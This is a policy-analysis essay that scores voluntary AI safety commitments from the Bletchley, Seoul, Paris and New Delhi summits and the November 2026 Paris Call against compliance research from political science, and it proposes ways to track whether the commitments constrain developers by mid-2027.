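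It is too early to say whether the signing calmed the public, but campaigning continued. Two weeks later, in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) announced Team Human, a movement demanding an international agreement to slow AI down.

The Congress elected in November 2026 will be a better test, since it won't have an election a few weeks away. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the Democrats' gains could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. But a federal law may not add to developers' existing duties. A House draft from June 2026 would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and the Senate negotiators' draft would also override them. If Congress replaces the duties imposed by California, New York and Illinois with only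 the September promises, developers will have fewer obligations than before they signed.

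## What separated commitments that changed conduct from those that only reassured

Congress will decide whether the September promises weaken developers' duties, but earlier promises have already had different effects. On the same day in Seoul, companies promised to write safety frameworks by a deadline and to hold back dangerous models. The deadline probably led several of them to write frameworks, but nobody can point to a model that the other promise stopped. So a promise's effect seems to depend on its wording as well as the company's honesty.

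Nobody has polled the public about individual commitments, so researchers can compare only what developers and governments did afterwards. Promises that changed nothing could at most have reassured people, and many probably didn't reassure them either.

### What makes an agreement strong

Political scientists have studied for decades why governments keep some agreements and ignore others. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) rates agreements on three scales. Obligation is how far an agreement legally binds the parties. Precision is how clearly it defines what they must do. Delegation is how much authority they give a third party to interpret the rules and settle disputes.

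An agreement can be strong on one scale and weak on another. The 1963 treaty against testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act on European security is explicitly non-binding but fairly precise. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property is strong on all three scales.

Abbott and colleagues place the G7 in the lowest of their eight categories, alongside the balance of power. The Bletchley Declaration belongs there too. The Seoul company commitments are a little closer to the Helsinki Final Act, because they have no legal force but parts of them are precise.

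Agreements can also become stronger. In 1985 governments signed a binding but very general convention on the ozone layer. Two years later they added precise rules in the Montreal Protocol, and later a procedure for dealing with countries that broke them. Defenders of the AI summits hope for similar progress, though the ozone agreements began with a binding treaty and the summits did not. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a closer precedent, since governments adopted it as an aspiration and turned parts of it into binding law 18 years later. But Abbott and colleagues also describe rules on whaling that stayed about as strong as they had been, and rules on exchange rates that became weaker.

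Their scales describe agreements but don't predict whether anyone will comply. Other scholars had found that governments usually do comply, with little threat of punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, call these scholars the "managerial school". Its members blame most failures on vague texts, weak administration and changed circumstances, and recommend transparency because a government that expects others to discover its cheating has less to gain from it.

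Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high but doubt that it means much. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that kept its music budget, and finds equally few in both. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music. Similarly, governments may keep their promises because they promise only what they would have done anyway.

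In their view, the better measure is the "depth" of an agreement, meaning how far it makes a government depart from what it would otherwise have done. For an AI developer, depth is almost the same as constraint.

A tariff example shows why deep agreements are harder to sustain. Suppose two countries would each charge a 100% tariff without a treaty. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more in the short run by cheating while the other complies. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The only penalty for cheating is that the other country suspends the treaty. With a 5% interest rate, the threat of a two-period suspension is enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%, but even the threat of a permanent suspension can't protect a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the example's assumptions, but in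 general, deeper promises need heavier penalties.

Publishing a safety framework is comparable to the 5% cut, and the threat of a few bad headlines may be enough to enforce it. Holding back a finished model while rivals release theirs is a much deeper commitment, and embarrassment is unlikely to enforce it.

Studies of G7 and G20 promises have the same difficulty. Researchers at the University of Toronto take a sample of each member's promises and grade whether it kept them fully, partly or not at all. But a government can earn full marks by promising to continue what it was already doing.

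### Six features and nine commitments

This research suggests six features to look for in a summit commitment.

| Feature | A commitment earns a point if |
|---|---|
| Stated act | An outsider could tell what would count as doing it |
| Date | It must happen by a set day or event |
| Responsible party | Each named signatory must act on its own, so none can wait for the others |
| Inspectable product | Keeping the promise leaves something the public can examine |
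| Outside checker | Somebody other than the promiser is in a position to establish whether it was kept |
| Cost for default | The signatories attached a penalty to breaking it |

A stated act, a date and a responsible party make a commitment precise. An outside checker is a modest form of delegation. A consequence for default substitutes for legal obligation, because company pledges are not binding under international law. The inspectable product comes from the managerial school's emphasis on transparency. None of these six features measures depth, which must be judged separately.

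Half a point means the signatories only partly met the test, for example by promising an action but keeping control of its main terms.

| Commitment | Act | Date | Party | Product | Checker | Cost | Total | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley: general wording of the declaration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No visible change by any developer |
| Bletchley: international scientific report | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | Arrived before the Seoul summit, and two full editions followed |
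| Bletchley: government testing of models | ½ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2½ | Slow start, then frequent tests, with interruptions |
| Seoul: publish a safety framework | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 12 of 20 companies did, up to nine of them for the first time |
| Seoul: report publicly on safety and outside testing | ½ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2½ | Several reports came late or not at all |
| Seoul: hold back a model that is too dangerous | ½ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1½ | No known case, and Anthropic withdrew its own promise to pause |
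| Seoul: ministers' proposals on severe risk | ½ | 1 | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 2 | Absent from the Paris statement |
| Paris 2025: start a UN dialogue and scientific panel | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | The dialogue took place, but governments had already promised it |
| New Delhi: companies' pledges on usage data and languages | ½ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1½ | Neither pledge could delay a model |

The two commitments with four points have the best record. Those with two or two and a half were met late or unevenly, were forgotten, or repeated an existing promise. No commitment below two points visibly changed what a developer did.

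However, both commitments with four points were promises to write a document. Writing a document is easier than delaying a model, and a document is also easy to date and inspect. So the scores may partly measure how little a promise required, which is what Downs and colleagues warned about. The scientific report is the clearest example, because Bengio's team delivered it but no developer had to do anything as a result.

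xAI's conduct helps to separate wording from cost. It published a draft framework in early 2025, around the Seoul deadline. It released Grok 4 that July without publishing a safety report alongside it. The same company had promised both documents, but only the framework had a date. This is suggestive rather than conclusive, since a safety report is due just when a company is racing to release a product, and it may contain embarrassing results.

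Only the testing agreement had a checker, and no summit commitment had a penalty, so we can learn almost nothing from the table about the effects of either. Laws are better for studying them. California's rule on safety reports has all six features if we count the state attorney general as the checker, but it has been in force for less than a year.

### Cases that do not fit

All 20 Seoul signatories agreed to the same text on safety frameworks, but eight broke the promise, so the wording can't explain why some companies kept it and others didn't. Members of the Frontier Model Forum did much better than the others. A company's resources, fame and existing habits therefore mattered, and the six features leave them out.

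The testing agreement is harder to classify. It set no deadline or penalty, and most of the main developers were slow to honour it. Leading developers later let the British institute test models before release, although the agreement was no stricter. By then the institute had more staff and expertise, and OpenAI found its reports useful. Cooperation probably grew because it benefited both sides.

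The British institute's access to new models then stopped for a while. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them, according to The Next Web's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026), which cites Politico. An American official said the administration wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, which was available only to a group of American organisations. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

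The United States had itself signed the Bletchley testing statement. By 11 October the administration had dropped its request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

The request was private and informal, and it would score badly on several of the six features. It still seems to have changed Anthropic's conduct more quickly than the Bletchley agreement had. Anthropic had good reason to take it seriously, because earlier in 2026 the government had blocked the company from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to The Next Web, citing Bloomberg. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

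This supports Downs and colleagues on penalties but not the table's way of counting them, because a penalty works if the promiser expects it, whether or not the text mentions it. This also makes it harder to credit the summits, since a developer that holds back a model in 2026 may be obeying the US government rather than keeping a promise.

It would be a mistake to add a seventh feature, such as "a powerful government wants it", to make the scheme fit this case as well. Anyone who lists features in 2026 already knows that the frameworks appeared and that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and can easily choose features that produce the right ranking. Taking most of the features from research published in 1996 and 2000 reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because that research contains many other ideas we could have picked instead.

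The scores are also fragile. There are only nine commitments, four involve the same small group of companies, and giving each feature equal weight is arbitrary. Much of the apparent pattern depends on the date column. Without it, the testing agreement and the Seoul reporting promise would both be within half a point of the safety frameworks. Only three of the nine commitments had a date. Signatories mostly kept two of those and let the third lapse, perhaps because the ministers in Seoul called their proposals an "ambition" and made no particular government responsible.

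A new commitment, scored before anyone knows its results, is a fairer test.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, President Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and by video. Many of them signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. In its *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026), the French president's office promised "concrete actions" on the safety of the most advanced models. The meeting was not part of the AI summit series. The signatories cite the Seoul company commitments among the efforts they are building on, but do not mention the Bletchley Declaration, the 2025 Paris statement or the New Delhi Declaration.

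In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), governments and companies again name severe dangers, including misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over a model. Five of their promises are specific enough to score.

| Paris Call promise | Act | Date | Party | Product | Checker | Cost | Total |
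|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers build ways to shut models down | ½ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1½ |
| Developers support independent evaluation | ½ | 0 | 1 | 0 | ½ | 0 | 2 |
| Signatories publish findings in a shared repository | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Signatories improve reporting of serious incidents | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Governments give whistleblowers safe channels | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

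Shutdown mechanisms attracted the most attention. Developers promised reliable ways to switch off any model "within their control", including models still in training or available only to their own staff. Covering these models is useful because a model can do damage during testing. But the developers did not say when they would use the mechanism, and a company can already switch off a model that runs on its own servers. The phrase "within their control" also excludes copies of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, which both signed, publish such models. The developers acknowledged the risk that people will strip the safeguards from these models, but promised nothing specific about it.

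Developers agreed to support independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then added "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A promise to act consistently with existing practices has almost no depth in Downs and colleagues' sense.

In the stronger sentence just before it, all the signatories committed themselves to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. The effect of this commitment depends on whether a country has such standards. The EU and California already have laws that developers must obey, but Britain has not yet passed one.

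The shared repository is the easiest promise to check, because by next summer it will either be open to the public or not. The signatories agreed to publish the "non-sensitive" findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public collection, which could include the methods evaluators use to attack models and the results of stress tests. But they did not say who will build it, pay for it or decide what is sensitive, so each signatory can wait for the others to act.

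The language on incidents is the weakest of the five. Signatories "recognize the value" of better reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". This is less than American companies already have to do. California's law requires them to report serious incidents, and President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times.

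Governments, not developers, made the highest-scoring promise, which was to offer employees confidential channels for reporting dangers without fear of retaliation. These channels could matter a great deal, because outsiders rarely see the documents that would show whether a commitment changed a company's decision.

None of the Paris Call's five promises has a date. Judging by the six features, the whistleblower channels are the most likely to appear, the repository will probably be late or incomplete, and the other three will probably have little visible effect on developers. No promise in the earlier table that scored below four clearly made a developer accept a burden, so the scheme suggests that the Paris Call will do little to constrain developers.

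### Who signed, and who objected

Published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups, and describes the list as still open. The most recent official list, which the Dutch government published the next morning, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, making nine countries, but omits Sakana AI, a Japanese developer. The nine remaining companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Neither government explained the difference.

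Even the text of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) varies between published versions. The Canadian version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent priorities, and the Dutch and Élysée versions add "verification". The organisers may still have been settling the wording as leaders signed.

The missing signatories matter more than the differences between lists. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Of the six companies that had signed the White House commitment six weeks earlier, only OpenAI and Anthropic signed in Paris, and only five of the 20 Seoul signatories did.

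Google did sign the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for a "human-centred" approach to AI. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit focused on British-American relations, drafted them after King Charles III invited developers to a meeting in Scotland. They were public by 4 December, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Companies can now choose among several voluntary texts, so a company that dislikes one can show goodwill by signing another.

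The absence of some companies weakens the Paris Call as a constraint, because signatories may fear losing ground to Google or Meta. It may also make the Call less reassuring. In the experiments on environmental pledges, voluntary programmes reduced demand for strict rules most when a whole industry joined, and much of the AI industry did not join the Paris Call.

Macron presented the result more confidently than the text justifies. In a post quoted by Stanciuc, he wrote that everyone had made commitments on independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, and that each participant's commitment "guaranteed" safety. The post left out the text's qualifications about what is appropriate. It also warned of real risks to collective security, so it might have either worried or comforted a reader. Edelman would have recognised this pairing of a serious threat with a broad assurance.

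CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, said the Paris call "lacks teeth", and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. In September 2025, CeSIA had helped to launch the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no developer may cross, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Those limits would build on companies' voluntary commitments and hold all advanced developers to the same thresholds. The Paris signatories met seven weeks before that deadline and set no limits or penalties.

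None of the signatories seems to have replied to CeSIA publicly. They could argue that governments and companies need a common way to measure dangerous abilities before they can agree on shared limits, and developing one is the first commitment in the Paris Call. Anthropic's trouble with its biological thresholds gives that argument some weight. But the signatories set no date for agreeing on the measurements either, so the same argument could justify postponing limits indefinitely. CeSIA's criticism is right about the current text.

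### How to find out by mid-2027

Partnership on AI has offered to track the promises made at past and future AI summits. It planned to review progress with others at two 2026 meetings, the AI for Good summit and the UN's Global Dialogue, and has been inviting people to regular calls to prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts.

This would provide a checker, which most summit commitments have lacked, but perhaps not an independent one. Partnership on AI's event at the New Delhi summit had a keynote from a Microsoft executive and a panellist from Google DeepMind. METR, SaferAI and the Midas Project have already graded companies' safety frameworks, and their disagreements are a reason to have several trackers. Trackers can only report broken promises, so any consequences for the company have to come from customers, regulators or legislators.

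Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on promises like those in the Paris Call after about six months. Reports on the Paris Call would then be due on 9 May 2027, six weeks before the Geneva summit opens. The Swiss hosts could request reports from every company and set aside a session to discuss them. This would take little effort and give the Paris promises a reporting date, which they lack.

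By then, several things would count as evidence of constraint. The repository would be open and would contain unflattering results from more than one company, in a form readers can compare. A developer would have published the conditions under which it will stop training a model or using it internally, or reported that it had stopped. An outside evaluator would have had enough time with a model to find a serious problem, and the developer would have delayed the release to fix it. Giving the British institute early access would not be enough, because leading developers were doing that before they signed.

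Comparing companies would make the evidence stronger. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed the Paris Call, while Google, Meta and xAI did not. If the signatories become more open about outside testing and internal shutdowns and the others don't, the call may be part of the reason. If all six improve together, the New York and Illinois laws that take effect in January 2027 are a more likely cause. Even a difference between the two groups would be open to doubt, because the signatories may already have been planning to do more.

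The whistleblower promise needs a different comparison, between the signing governments' laws before and after November 2026, because reporting channels that already existed are not evidence of change.

Britain may provide another sign, since it wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). If its proposals turn the Paris promises into duties with deadlines and name who must carry them out, the staged view will gain some support, though G20 promises are also voluntary. If British ministers instead cite the Paris Call as a reason not to legislate at home, as their predecessors cited the Seoul agreements, the evidence will favour the critics.
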